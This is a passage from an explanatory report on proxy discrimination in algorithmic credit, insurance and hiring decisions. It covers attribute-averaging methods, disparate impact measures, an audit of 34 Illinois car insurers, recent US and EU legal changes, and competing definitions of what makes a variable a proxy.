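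Lindholm and colleagues ran a similar test with 100,000 simulated customers. Only women aged 20 to 40 had childbirth costs, and 80% of smokers were women. Neural networks trained without sex as an input predicted higher childbirth costs for smokers. Networks trained with sex as an input learned that smoking was irrelevant to those costs, and the averaged prices came close to the true ones. A simpler model that couldn't represent the age limits properly produced poor prices. The researchers argue that these prices were still free of discrimination because the averaging step uses no information about which customers are likely to be women. They are right about the averaging step, but the young-women example shows that a proxy can absorb part of the attribute's effect earlier, when the insurer fits the model.

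A very strong proxy causes a different problem. To average over sex, the insurer needs an expected cost for both men and women with every combination of features, but no man has a degree from a women's college. The insurer could use only the expected cost for women, but that fails once another customer has a degree from a men's college, which no woman has. Lindholm and colleagues suggest dropping the feature or assuming that sex has the same effect whatever college someone attended, which the data can't confirm.

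The problem grows with the number of protected attributes, since the insurer needs reliable costs for each combination of sex, race, age group and so on. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) proposes a method for several attributes at once.

### Permission to collect and use the data

A lender needs data on protected attributes to use this method, and Regulation B generally stops American lenders outside the mortgage market from collecting it. It is unsettled whether a lender that did have the data could use it in training and average it out afterwards. A critic can object that race influenced the weights, and a supporter can answer that two applicants who differ only in race get the same score.

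Yang and Dobbie (2020) argue in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* that criminal court algorithms can uphold equal protection, the American constitutional rule against unequal treatment by the state, by including race in the estimation and neutralising it in the predictions. They reason that nobody's prediction then depends on their race. According to Chicago Policy Review's *The Dubious Nature of “Race Blind” Predictive Algorithms in the Courtroom*, no legal rule prohibits using race as an input in this setting, though many people assume the Constitution does.

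Prince and Schwarcz (2020), writing in the *Iowa Law Review*, list several possible remedies for proxy discrimination by AI. One is to make firms collect and disclose data on the protected groups their decisions affect. Another is to require models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables. Firms need data on protected groups to build such models, so the second remedy depends on the first unless they already hold the data.

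European insurers are better placed to cancel proxies for sex than for most other protected attributes, because they may still collect data on sex as long as it doesn't affect what an individual pays. An averaged price appears to meet this condition, since a man and a woman whose other features are the same pay the same price.

Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are harder to use than sex or age, because the General Data Protection Regulation classes them as special categories of data, which organisations may not process without a specific exception, such as explicit consent. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds an exception. It lets providers of high-risk AI systems process special categories where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must limit who has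 access, may not pass the data to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. High-risk systems include those for credit scoring, recruitment, and pricing life and health insurance, but not motor insurance. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems.

Article 10(5) fits a one-off audit better than averaging. An insurer that refits its model every year needs the attribute every year, and it is unclear how it could also meet a duty to delete the data once the bias is gone. The Act also requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination but, as Ceccon and colleagues point out, doesn't define how.

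Even where the law allows insurers to ask about protected attributes, customers may object. Lindholm and colleagues expect people to find questions about their religion or sexual orientation intrusive when they see no reason for them, and expect some to give false answers. Strahilevitz, in *Privacy versus Antidiscrimination*, argues that keeping information private also has drawbacks, because employers who lack facts about an applicant rely more on generalisations about groups. He cites evidence that criminal background checks may help Black men as a whole when they apply for jobs. Because these checks help employers judge applicants individually, his example supports collecting better data on relevant features more directly than it supports collecting data on race.

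One compromise is to collect the attribute with deliberate random errors. Each customer could answer truthfully with a known probability and otherwise give the opposite answer, so that no single reply reveals much. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) studies how to set averaged prices when the insurer has only privacy-protected versions of the sensitive data.

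### When the attribute is only an estimate

Errors in recording the protected attribute leave some of the proxy effect in place. Suppose the insurer with two postcodes has the wrong group recorded for 10% of its customers, chosen at random. In the first postcode, 31% of the customers recorded as B actually belong to A, so their average cost is about 169 instead of 200. Customers recorded as A cost about 103. The insurer averages these two figures and charges 136 instead of 150. In the second postcode, the same errors lead it to charge 164.

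| Share of records that are wrong | Price in first postcode | Price in second postcode | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 10% | 136 | 164 | 28 |
| 25% | 125 | 175 | 49 |
| 50% | 120 | 180 | 60 |

If 10% of the records list the wrong group, almost half of the blind model's price difference between postcodes returns. If 50% are wrong, the records contain no information about the group, and the prices are the same as the blind model's.

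If the errors are random and the insurer knows how common they are, it can correct for them. In the first postcode, 74% of customers would be recorded as A. With a 10% error rate, members of A have a 90% chance of being recorded as A, and members of B have a 10% chance. The insurer can subtract 10% from 74% and divide the result by the difference between those chances, 80%, to get the true share of A, which is also 80%. It can recover each group's true costs in the same way. This is why deliberate blurring does less harm than accidental errors of the same size.

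The errors in BISG estimates of race aren't random, because the estimates depend partly on the customer's address. If a lender estimated race from postcode alone, everyone in a postcode would get the same probability, and the model couldn't separate the effect of race from that of the postcode. Surnames add some independent information, but they distinguish some groups much better than others. Common ways of combining BISG estimates with outcomes also give biased results when race is related to the outcome among people with the same surname and location. This is likely in lending if income or wealth differs between racial groups within a neighbourhood.

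Estimated attributes also cause problems for other corrections. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) study methods that aim to give two groups the same distribution of predictions, a stricter goal than removing proxy effects. They found that estimating each person's group and then correcting as if the estimate were true generally fails to reach that goal. Their method instead uses the probability that a person belongs to each group. It doesn't need the attribute to make predictions, but the training data must include it.

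## The case for judging decisions by their results

Rules about inputs can fail without anyone noticing, for example when many weak proxies pass a screen that would catch one strong proxy. Some people therefore think regulators should focus less on a model's inputs and more on its outputs. Regulators would measure how approvals or prices differ between groups, ask the firm to justify any large gap, and ask whether another model would have worked about as well with a smaller gap.

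Disparate impact law is based on judging decisions by their results. An auditor can do this for a model with any number of features, without seeing its formula. The auditor can also catch a firm that chose its proxies on purpose, and nobody has to prove intent. But the auditor needs to know, or estimate, which group each person belongs to.

### The adverse impact ratio

The adverse impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by the rate for the most successful group. Suppose an employer hires 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women who apply. The ratio is 21% ÷ 30% = 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination, so the employer should be ready to show that its selection method relates to the job. A Californian panel drew up the rule in the early 1970s, and federal agencies adopted it for employment in 1978. In the two-district city,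 the lender that relied on postcodes approved 20% of group A and 80% of group B, so its ratio was 0.25.

The ratio is only a rough guide. If a firm hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 1. The result also depends on whether the auditor counts approvals or refusals. A lender that approves 90% of one group and 75% of another passes with a ratio of 0.83, although it refuses the second group two and a half times as often.

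Scores and prices need a different measure because they aren't yes-or-no decisions. One option is the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. In the city, the average predicted risks differ by 8.6 points and the standard deviation of all the predictions is 7.2, so the result is 1.2. According to Kumar and colleagues, this measure has a precedent in credit cases, while the four-fifths rule comes from employment law. They add that a plaintiff usually can't win a credit case by comparing raw approval rates, because higher courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants.

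### Conditional demographic parity

Demographic parity means that two groups get the same average decision or price. Conditional demographic parity requires this only among people who are alike on a list of legitimate factors. Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants with high incomes and 40% of those with low incomes, whatever their group:

| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
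| High income | 20 of 25 | 60 of 75 |
| Low income | 30 of 75 | 10 of 25 |
| All applicants | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The adverse impact ratio is 50% ÷ 70%, or 0.71, so the lender fails the four-fifths rule. But it meets conditional parity if income is on the list, because the groups have equal approval rates at each income level.

The verdict depends heavily on which features are on that list. If postcode were included, the lender in the two-district city would pass, since it refuses everyone in the east and approves everyone in the west. Judging by results therefore still requires someone to decide which features can justify a gap.

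Judging decisions by their results also requires choosing a measure of fairness. Huang and Hooker note that several common fairness criteria can't all hold at once unless the groups have the same underlying rate of the outcome. An auditor who tests for one criterion may therefore clear a firm that would fail under another criterion.

### Searching for less discriminatory alternatives

Even a gap with a good business reason may be larger than necessary. To find out, a lender can fit many models with different features and settings, then compare their accuracy and gaps. It discards the models that predict clearly worse and looks among the rest for one with a smaller gap.

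There are often many candidates, because overall accuracy doesn't depend on which group's members the errors fall on. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and enough money for 600 loans of equal size:

| Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 300 |
| 50% | 100 | 100 |
| 10% | 200 | 100 |

The lender approves the 500 applicants with a 90% chance of repaying, then has to pick 100 of the 200 with a 50% chance. Any 100 of them would give the same expected number of repaid loans.

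| Who gets the last 100 loans | A approved | B approved | Adverse impact ratio | Loans repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group B only | 40% | 80% | 0.50 | 500 |
| 50 from each group | 50% | 70% | 0.71 | 500 |
| Group A only | 60% | 60% | 1.00 | 500 |

The lender can't pick applicants by group, since that would be disparate treatment, but weighting features differently can have a similar effect. Perhaps more of group A's borderline applicants have good rent records, while more of group B's have long credit files. A model that gives a little more weight to rent would approve more applicants from group A. Fitting only for accuracy gives no reason to choose this model over one that gives more weight to credit files.

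Real applicants rarely tie exactly, but a small loss of accuracy can still allow a large change in the gap, up to 20 points in the earlier example based on Höltgen and Oliver's formula.

A search can also find improvements that aren't real. With 500 test applicants in each group and approval rates around 60%, the measured gap has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. A lender that compares hundreds of models will probably find some that look fairer by luck, so it should check its final choice on new data.

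The search also raises a legal concern, because the lender uses records of race to compare models. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled that a city had committed disparate treatment by refusing to promote white firefighters who had passed an exam. The city had feared a disparate impact suit from Black and Hispanic firefighters, who had failed more often. One reason to treat the lender's search differently is that it compares models before anyone applies, so it doesn't take away a result that someone has already earned.

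### Testing 34 car insurers

Huang and Hooker tested the prices of 34 Illinois car insurers for a proxy effect and for conditional parity, using quotes that the news organisation ProPublica had published in 2017. Every insurer had quoted for the same driver in 923 zip codes. She was a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit, no accidents and a 2016 Toyota Camry. Quotes averaged $482 a year in the 104 zip codes where at least half of the residents weren't white, compared with $356 elsewhere, a difference of 35%. The average cost of claims per insured car was only 12% higher in those 104 zip codes.

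The proxy test compares a feature's weight with and without the protected attribute, as Pope and Sydnor had done. For each insurer, one regression relates its quotes to each area's claims cost, and another adds an indicator for the 104 majority-minority zip codes. Huang and Hooker flagged an insurer if the weight on claims cost changed by a statistically significant amount and by more than 10% of its original value. They describe the 10% threshold as their own judgement.

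Statistical significance depends on the standard error, which estimates how much a result would vary by chance. The usual formula for it assumes that each quote equals a value on a straight line plus random noise. That could be reasonable for claims, since two identical drivers can have different luck on the road. But a pricing algorithm normally returns the same price for the same profile, so the distance between a quote and the fitted line reflects a mismatch between the line and the insurer's pricing formula rather than chance. That mismatch may be larger in some areas than in others.

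The auditor's sample of profiles and places can still vary, so Huang and Hooker used a "sandwich" formula, which uses each quote's own distance from the fitted line instead of assuming the same random spread everywhere. In the parity test, the corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the usual ones. The usual formula overstated the errors for some insurers and understated them for others, so an auditor couldn't have fixed the problem by adding a safety margin.

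The proxy test has a further problem, because it measures the difference between two estimates, a and b. The variance of a difference is

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2Cov(a, b)

The two regressions use the same quotes, so their estimates tend to rise and fall together, and the errors they share cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. Similarly, if a scale always reads 2 kg too high, weighing a person with and without a coat still gives the right weight for the coat. Auditors usually treat the regressions as independent, which drops the last term, the covariance, and so ignores this cancellation. Including the covariance made the standard errors 92% smaller on average.

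The table shows five of the insurers. The z-score is the change in the weight divided by its standard error, and a z-score above 1.645 counts as significant.

| Insurer | Change in weight | Usual z-score | Corrected z-score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers Automobile | 22.2% | 1.07 | 12.59 | Yes |
| Metropolitan Property & Casualty | 12.5% | 1.34 | 15.73 | Yes |
| Geico Indemnity | 10.2% | 0.58 | 7.09 | Yes |
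| Metropolitan Group Property & Casualty | 9.3% | 0.96 | 11.59 | No |
| Garrison Property & Casualty | 7.8% | 0.32 | 4.00 | No |

The usual formula flagged none of the 34 insurers. With the corrected formula, the change was significant for all 34, and for 16 it also exceeded the 10% threshold.

For the parity test, Huang and Hooker compared zip codes after allowing for claims cost and for whether the area was in Chicago. Every insurer charged more in majority-minority zip codes. The difference ranged from $34 to $158 a year, or 9% to 43%.

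They also reversed the burden of proof. An ordinary test clears an insurer unless there is statistical evidence of a gap, so an insurer can pass because its sample is small. Under their equivalence test, an insurer passes only if there is statistical evidence that its gap is within a set tolerance. If the sample is too small to tell, the result is "insufficient information". To pass, an insurer's price ratio had to satisfy the four-fifths rule, and its gap had to be less than 5% of the average premium ($18.51). All 34 insurers failed. Garrison's prices were 9% higher in majority-minority zip codes, which is well within the four-fifths rule, so it failed only because of the 5% limit.

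The two sets of results are not independent evidence. By the omitted-variable formula, the change in an insurer's weight on claims cost equals its parity gap multiplied by the slope from a regression that predicts the flag from claims cost. All 34 insurers quoted in the same 923 zip codes, so they share the same slope, about 0.09. An insurer with a larger parity gap must therefore have a larger change in its weight, before the change is expressed as a percentage. The proxy test also used the state's figure for claims cost, which may not be an input in any insurer's formula, so an insurer flagged by the test might have no proxy of this kind in its model.

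Data on zip codes can't show what individual drivers of different races pay. If 60% of minority drivers and 10% of white drivers lived in areas where insurance cost $100 more, minority drivers would pay an average of $50 more than white drivers. The quotes are for only one type of driver, and they are not premiums anyone paid. The claims costs are from 2012–2014, several years before the quotes, and combine all insurers' customers. Huang and Hooker offer the results as an illustration of their method, not as a definitive audit of any company.

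### When groups differ in risk

The insurance industry contested ProPublica's original analysis, arguing that the state's average claims cost was a poor substitute for each insurer's own estimate of risk. If the state's figure understates the cost of insuring drivers in majority-minority zip codes, the flag will reflect the missing risk. An insurer that charged everyone exactly their expected cost would then fail the parity test. A regulator could check this with the insurers' own claims records, but the public data aren't enough to tell.

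Critics make the same point about results in general: a gap in decisions may reflect a real difference in risk. Comparing default rates among approved borrowers may seem to solve this, since a lender that holds one group to a stricter standard should end up with fewer defaults in that group. But approval rates and default rates can both mislead when risk is distributed differently in the two groups. Suppose each group has 100 applicants:

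| Risk of default | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 | 50 |
| 6% | 30 | 0 |
| 9% | 30 | 20 |
| 20% | 10 | 30 |

One lender refuses anyone with a risk above 10%. Another uses that cutoff for group B but refuses members of group A above 7%.

| Lender | A approved | B approved | Adverse impact ratio | Default rate, A | Default rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cutoff for both groups | 90 | 70 | 0.78 | 5.7% | 4.0% |
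| Stricter cutoff for group A | 60 | 70 | 0.86 | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The lender with one standard fails the four-fifths rule, and its default rates make it look too lenient towards group A, while the lender that discriminates against group A passes the rule and has equal default rates. Discrimination here affects only people near the cutoff, but a group's average default rate also depends on how many very safe borrowers it has.

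Supporters can reply that an auditor should compare people with the same risk. Among applicants with a 9% risk, the second lender approves everyone in group B and no one in group A, which exposes the double standard. Courts prefer to compare qualified applicants for a similar reason. But this method works only if the auditor can estimate risk about equally well in both groups, and faulty records can distort the auditor's estimates as easily as the lender's.

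Closing a gap in approvals can also cost money. With the same cutoff for both groups, the first lender expects about 8 defaults on 160 loans. To approve as many people in group B as in group A, it would have to make 20 more loans, each with a 20% risk of default. That would add 4 expected defaults, a 50% increase in defaults for a 12.5% increase in loans. To satisfy the four-fifths rule, it would need only two more loans, which would add 0.4 expected defaults.

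Disparate impact law requires neither, since a lender may keep a gap that it can justify if no comparable alternative has a smaller one. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2022 that nobody had successfully challenged credit scores under this law. Regulators had interpreted business need fairly broadly, and lenders could credibly argue that scores led to more loans for minority applicants than other methods did.

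Another objection is that firms may respond by building worse models. Huang and Hooker cite research suggesting that firms invest less in accuracy when they expect to have to equalise results, and cut back most where better models would matter most. This counts against rules that fix the permitted gap in advance. A duty to look for less discriminatory alternatives gives a firm more reason to build better models, although a firm that fears lawsuits may avoid looking in case it finds such an alternative.

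### What the law now requires

US federal support for judging decisions by their results has shrunk quickly. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as possible. *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, quotes the order's argument that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not outcomes". The order can't change statutes or court precedents, but agencies can change their own rules and stop bringing cases.

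In credit, a rule dated 22 April 2026 removed disparate impact, or the "effects test", from Regulation B. The rule, in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself doesn't recognise disparate impact liability. Federal courts had accepted such claims under the Act since the 1980s, according to Kumar and colleagues, but the Supreme Court had never ruled on the question. The new rule also bars lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, which some lenders had used to narrow gaps directly.

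The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that in August the Federal Trade Commission, which can enforce the Act against nonbank lenders, also stopped pursuing disparate impact claims.

Opponents have filed two lawsuits against the credit rule, the first in a federal court in Washington, DC. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to Rouzer. If either court strikes down the removal of the effects test, the test will return to Regulation B.

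Housing law has changed less. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages, allows disparate impact claims. In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to withdraw its regulations on these claims and leave the matter to the courts.

In August, HUD (2026) also proposed to remove disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. The Justice Department had already removed it from its own funding rules in December 2025. Williams (2026), in *HUD Proposes to Eliminate Agency's Title VI Disparate Impact Regulations*, explains that the August notice made no further changes to the Fair Housing Act proposal. Comments closed on 9 October, and neither HUD proposal has been adopted. Even if HUD adopts both, the 2015 decision will still allow people to sue, so a mortgage lender has more reason than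 a credit card company to keep measuring its gaps.

State law is another reason to judge decisions by their results. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general, including those of California, New York and Illinois, issued joint guidance on discrimination. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* argues that disparate impact liability remains enforceable because neither the president nor an agency can rewrite laws that Congress passed. Smith's (2026) *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* reports that the guidance covers lending, housing, employment, education and healthcare. The guidance creates no new obligations. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, a legal briefing on the credit rule, also warns lenders not to abandon disparate impact analysis, since the Fair Housing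 Act and many state laws still provide for it.

Some state insurance regulators do more than ask firms to justify a gap after someone complains. Huang and Hooker report that Colorado and New York now require firms to show that their pricing systems don't discriminate against protected groups. They trace Colorado's statistical tests to a 2023 draft regulation on life insurance underwriting, and New York's to a 2024 document from its financial regulator. The tests in both correspond to the proxy and parity tests used on the Illinois quotes, although neither document names the criterion it applies. Colorado's draft includes a 5% limit on price gaps. An insurer that runs the proxy test with the usual standard errors could pass, as all 34 Illinois insurers did before the correction.

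## What makes a variable a proxy

A lender that screens features by correlation would drop a postcode that correlates with race. A lender that refits its model with race included might keep it, if the postcode's weight hardly changed. The two tests rest on different definitions of a proxy. Part of the disagreement among the four views comes from this, because their supporters don't have the same thing in mind. Four definitions are in common use:

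- Correlation: a feature is a proxy if it correlates with the protected attribute.
- Recovery: a feature is a proxy if someone could work out the attribute from it.
- Borrowed prediction: a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the attribute.
- Intent: a feature is a proxy if someone chose it in order to discriminate.

*What is Proxy Discrimination?* breaks definitions like these into parts. "Capacity" is how well a feature can stand in for the attribute, and "use" is whether the feature affects the model's output. Correlation and recovery both measure capacity, so a feature can meet either definition without affecting the output. Borrowed prediction adds the causal claim that the model uses the feature because of its capacity. Intent concerns the person who built or chose the model. The paper finds no combination of these parts that is clearly necessary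 and sufficient for proxy discrimination, which it treats as a matter of degree.

### Correlation and recovery

Correlation with a protected attribute is the easiest definition of a proxy to apply, but it covers too much. Suppose a doctor uses a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele to predict who will develop sickle-cell anaemia. The allele is more common in some racial groups, so the result correlates with race. But it would be odd to call the result a proxy for race, since it has much more to do with the disease.

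Whether a variable is a proxy also depends on which population the analyst measures. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* describes a hypothetical feature that correlates strongly with race nationally in the United States and in Atlanta, but not in Georgia as a whole. A hiring tool sold nationally but used mostly in Atlanta could therefore pass or fail an audit depending on which population the auditor picked. A variable's usefulness as a proxy also depends on what other features are known. For example, the language someone speaks at home reveals much more about whether they are an immigrant if you know which country they live in.

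Recovery is stricter and has several versions. One requires the feature and the attribute to predict each other. If a gym has separate locker rooms for men and women, the room someone uses meets this condition for sex. Their locker number doesn't, because although it reveals their sex, you can't work out the number from their sex.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, require only that a proxy determine the protected attribute in some context. Their version of the German credit data contains no single women borrowing to buy a car, so any single applicant for a car loan is a man, although many single women borrow for other purposes. They describe a man whom the model rated a good risk for reasons that included his being single and wanting a car. His sex was not among the reasons, but in this dataset they could apply only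 to men. The weakness of this definition is that a gap in a small dataset can look like a general rule.

### Borrowed prediction

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that a variable must do more than correlate with a trait to be a proxy for it. They imagine a life insurer whose model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants. These variants greatly raise the risk of certain cancers. Membership correlates with being African American and with having a family history of these cancers, but the model uses it because of the cancer risk. If the insurer added genetic test results to the model, membership would probably stop predicting claims, whereas adding race would make little difference. Prince and Schwarcz therefore consider membership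 a proxy for genetic information but not for race, even though the higher prices fall mostly on African Americans.

This is the reasoning behind the omitted-variable test, and it suits people who want to give the model the protected attribute. It doesn't settle how much of a feature's predictive power must come from its link with the group. Prince and Schwarcz require only that the feature's usefulness come "at least in part" from that link, while Relman Colfax's standard for Upstart was "solely or largely". In Žliobaitė's example, education's weight fell from 128 to 100 when ethnicity was added to the model, so education is a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's standard but not under Relman Colfax's.

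Whether a variable acts as a proxy can also depend on what other data the lender uses. Adding job security, for example, could reduce how much of a postcode's predictive power comes from its correlation with group membership. Prince and Schwarcz therefore expect proxy discrimination to be smallest where the protected attribute stands in for something that firms can measure directly. They expect it to be largest where the attribute itself causes the outcome, as with genetic conditions, or where nobody knows why the two are linked.

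### Intent

Redlining is the standard example of a proxy chosen on purpose. Prince and Schwarcz note that insurance textbooks of the 1950s told underwriters to find out applicants' race and ethnicity. After laws banned the open use of race, many firms used district instead.

In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), the US Supreme Court distinguished using a variable that correlates with age from using it as a proxy for age. An employee claimed age discrimination after his employer fired him shortly before his pension vested. The Court held that years of service are distinct from age, even though the two correlate. It added that the case would be different if an employer had targeted people with a certain pension status because it assumed they were older.

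Such an employer could be wrong about the correlation and still intend to discriminate, so intent can be present without capacity. More often there is capacity without intent, because a fitting procedure picks up a proxy that nobody chose. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* discusses two legal scholars, Alexander and Cole, who hesitate to condemn proxies that nobody has noticed, partly because open use of race reinforces hostile attitudes and an unnoticed proxy doesn't. Two others, Grimmelmann and Westreich, object that a rule based on what employers know would discourage them from examining their models. They would require an employer to explain why its model's features predict good work, and would assume the model was using the protected attribute if the employer couldn't.

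### Four features compared

Pregnancy is an example of how widely the definitions can differ. Suppose a firm has 500 men and 500 women, and 20 of the women are pregnant. Every pregnant employee is a woman, but the correlation between pregnancy and sex is only 0.14, so a screen with a cutoff of 0.3 would keep the pregnancy variable, as it would the scholarship flag.

Now suppose the firm wants to predict absence over the next year. Pregnant employees will be away for 100 days and everyone else for 5. Pregnancy adds 95 days to the prediction whether or not the model includes sex, because women who aren't pregnant are away no more than men. By the borrowed-prediction definition, then, pregnancy isn't a proxy for sex. If the firm deleted pregnancy and kept sex, the model would predict 8.8 days for every woman and 5 for every man, so sex would be a proxy for pregnancy.

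| Feature and attribute | Correlation | Recovery | Borrowed prediction | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode and race | Yes, often strong | Not reliably by itself | Wholly in the two-district city, but it can also have an effect of its own | Yes in redlining |
| Credit score and race | Yes | No | Apparently not for the most part | Only with evidence of motive |
| Length of credit history and age | Yes | Only for long histories | Possibly in part | Only with evidence of motive |
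| Pregnancy and sex | Yes, but weak | Yes for anyone pregnant | No | Only with evidence of motive |

The entry for credit scores and borrowed prediction rests on the Federal Reserve's 2007 study of lending, in which a score rebuilt to be race-neutral hardly changed. Insurers also use credit information, and critics say it works as a proxy for race and income. Prince and Schwarcz find this plausible but unsupported, since much of the evidence suggests that credit information measures how careful policyholders are.

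The length of a person's credit history sets a minimum for their age but not a maximum. If people can't borrow before 18, someone with a 45-year history is at least 63, but someone with a two-year history could be a student or a recent immigrant of 50. A long history also gives a lender more evidence about how a person handles debt, which is a reason to expect it to predict default whatever the person's age.

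### Pregnancy in European law

European courts treat pregnancy as inseparable from sex. Of the statistical tests above, only recovery would lead one to expect this. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre refused to hire a woman because she was pregnant. The Court of Justice reasoned that an employer can turn down only women for that reason, so the refusal was direct sex discrimination. The classification matters because an employer can almost never justify direct discrimination, and the claimant doesn't have to prove intent.

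*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) examines when a feature is "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute. British courts look for an exact correspondence, which means that everyone the rule disadvantages must have the attribute, though the rule need not disadvantage everyone who has it. In *James v Eastleigh*, a council gave free swimming to people of state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Only men aged 60 to 64 lost out because of the difference, so the policy discriminated directly against men. Pregnancy also meets this test, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time.

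The Court of Justice has applied a less exact test. In *WABE* (2021), it held that a ban on all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief at work was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require a head covering. That ban would also apply to someone wearing a large political badge. Weerts and colleagues conclude that courts still want a deterministic link rather than a statistical one. A woman could say that she would not be pregnant but for her sex, whereas an applicant with a poor postcode could say only that people of another race are less likely to live there.

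Weerts and colleagues tried this on the Adult income data. The category "husband" contained 19,715 men and one woman, and "wife" contained 2,328 women and three men. They think a court would almost certainly accept the link to sex, since both words are defined by it. All 23 people born in Laos were recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, but they expect a court to reject this link because the sample is tiny and because the Court of Justice refused in *Jyske Finans* (2017) to presume someone's ethnic origin from their country of birth.

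Some learned proxies could meet the standard. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. Anyone who attended it and is above a certain age must be a man, though attendance alone doesn't establish this. A model that rewarded this combination would disadvantage women through a link as firm as the one in *James*. An advertising model could have the same effect if it used precise location data and learned to respond to visits to men's or women's toilets. Nobody knows how complicated a combination of variables the courts would accept.

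Most learned proxies are less exact than this. The hundred weak features discussed earlier identify a person's group correctly 98% of the time, but a model that used them to mark people down would also mark down a few members of the other group. Under the British test, that would be enough to defeat a claim of direct discrimination. The claimant could still argue indirect discrimination, which the firm may try to justify.

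A claimant also has to show that the proxy had a significant influence on the decision. If the proxy is a single feature, an auditor can test this by changing its value and seeing whether the score changes. A face recognition model has no single input for skin colour, so the auditor would need pairs of photographs that differed only in skin colour.

### A threshold for the model's output

In *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, a 2026 essay on American law, Swisher proposes examining a model's classifications rather than looking for proxies among its features. If the classifications carry too much information about a protected attribute, the law would presume discrimination. The firm would then have to show that it has a compelling interest and that no less discriminatory design exists. The plaintiff would not have to find the responsible feature, which may be impossible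 when hundreds of features interact.

The measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. For each combination of race and decision, the analyst takes its share of all applicants, p(x, y), and compares it with the share that would be expected if race and decision were unrelated:

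I = Σ p(x, y) × log₂[p(x, y) ÷ (p(x)p(y))]

Swisher's example is a hiring model that recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. White applicants who are recommended and Black applicants who are not each make up 40% of all applicants, rather than the 25% expected if recommendations were independent of race. The other two groups make up 10% each. The mutual information between race and recommendation is 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.25), or 0.278 bits. With an illustrative ceiling of 0.1 bits, the law would presume that this model discriminates.

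The same formula gives strange results for some other decisions. The two groups in the table are the same size in every row except the last.

| Decision rule | Mutual information | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends 80% of one group and 20% of the other | 0.278 bits | 0.25 |
| Recommends 60% of one group and 40% of the other | 0.029 bits | 0.67 |
| Recommends 2% of men and no women | 0.010 bits | 0 |
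| Rejects only pregnant applicants, who are 4% of the women | 0.020 bits | 0.96 |
| Rejects all of a 5% minority and half of everyone else | 0.048 bits | 0 |

Only the first rule exceeds the 0.1-bit ceiling. With equal groups and an overall recommendation rate of 50%, the two groups' rates would have to be about 68% and 32% to reach it, a gap far larger than the four-fifths rule allows. The third row is the most serious problem for hiring, where most applicants fail. If a tool recommends only 1% of applicants, its decisions contain 0.08 bits in total, so no pattern of recommendations could exceed the ceiling.

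Swisher also suggests dividing the result by the entropy of the protected attribute, meaning the uncertainty about it, and setting the ceiling at 10%. This would catch the rule against the 5% minority, which scores 17%. It wouldn't catch the employer who recommends only men. Sex has an entropy of one bit when the groups are equal in size, so dividing by it leaves the employer's score at 1%. Dividing by the entropy of the decision instead would raise that score to 12%, but lower the score of the rule against the minority to 5%. A legislature could apply both versions and use the higher result.

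When the groups really do differ in the outcome, mutual information also can't distinguish a model that is right about everyone from one that guesses people's group from their address. Suppose a job requires an electrician's licence, which 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants hold. If a model recommends exactly the people with licences, the mutual information between its recommendations and race is 0.278 bits. The figure is the same for the lender in the two-district city, which refused 80% of group A and 20% of group B because of a postcode that had no effect of its own.

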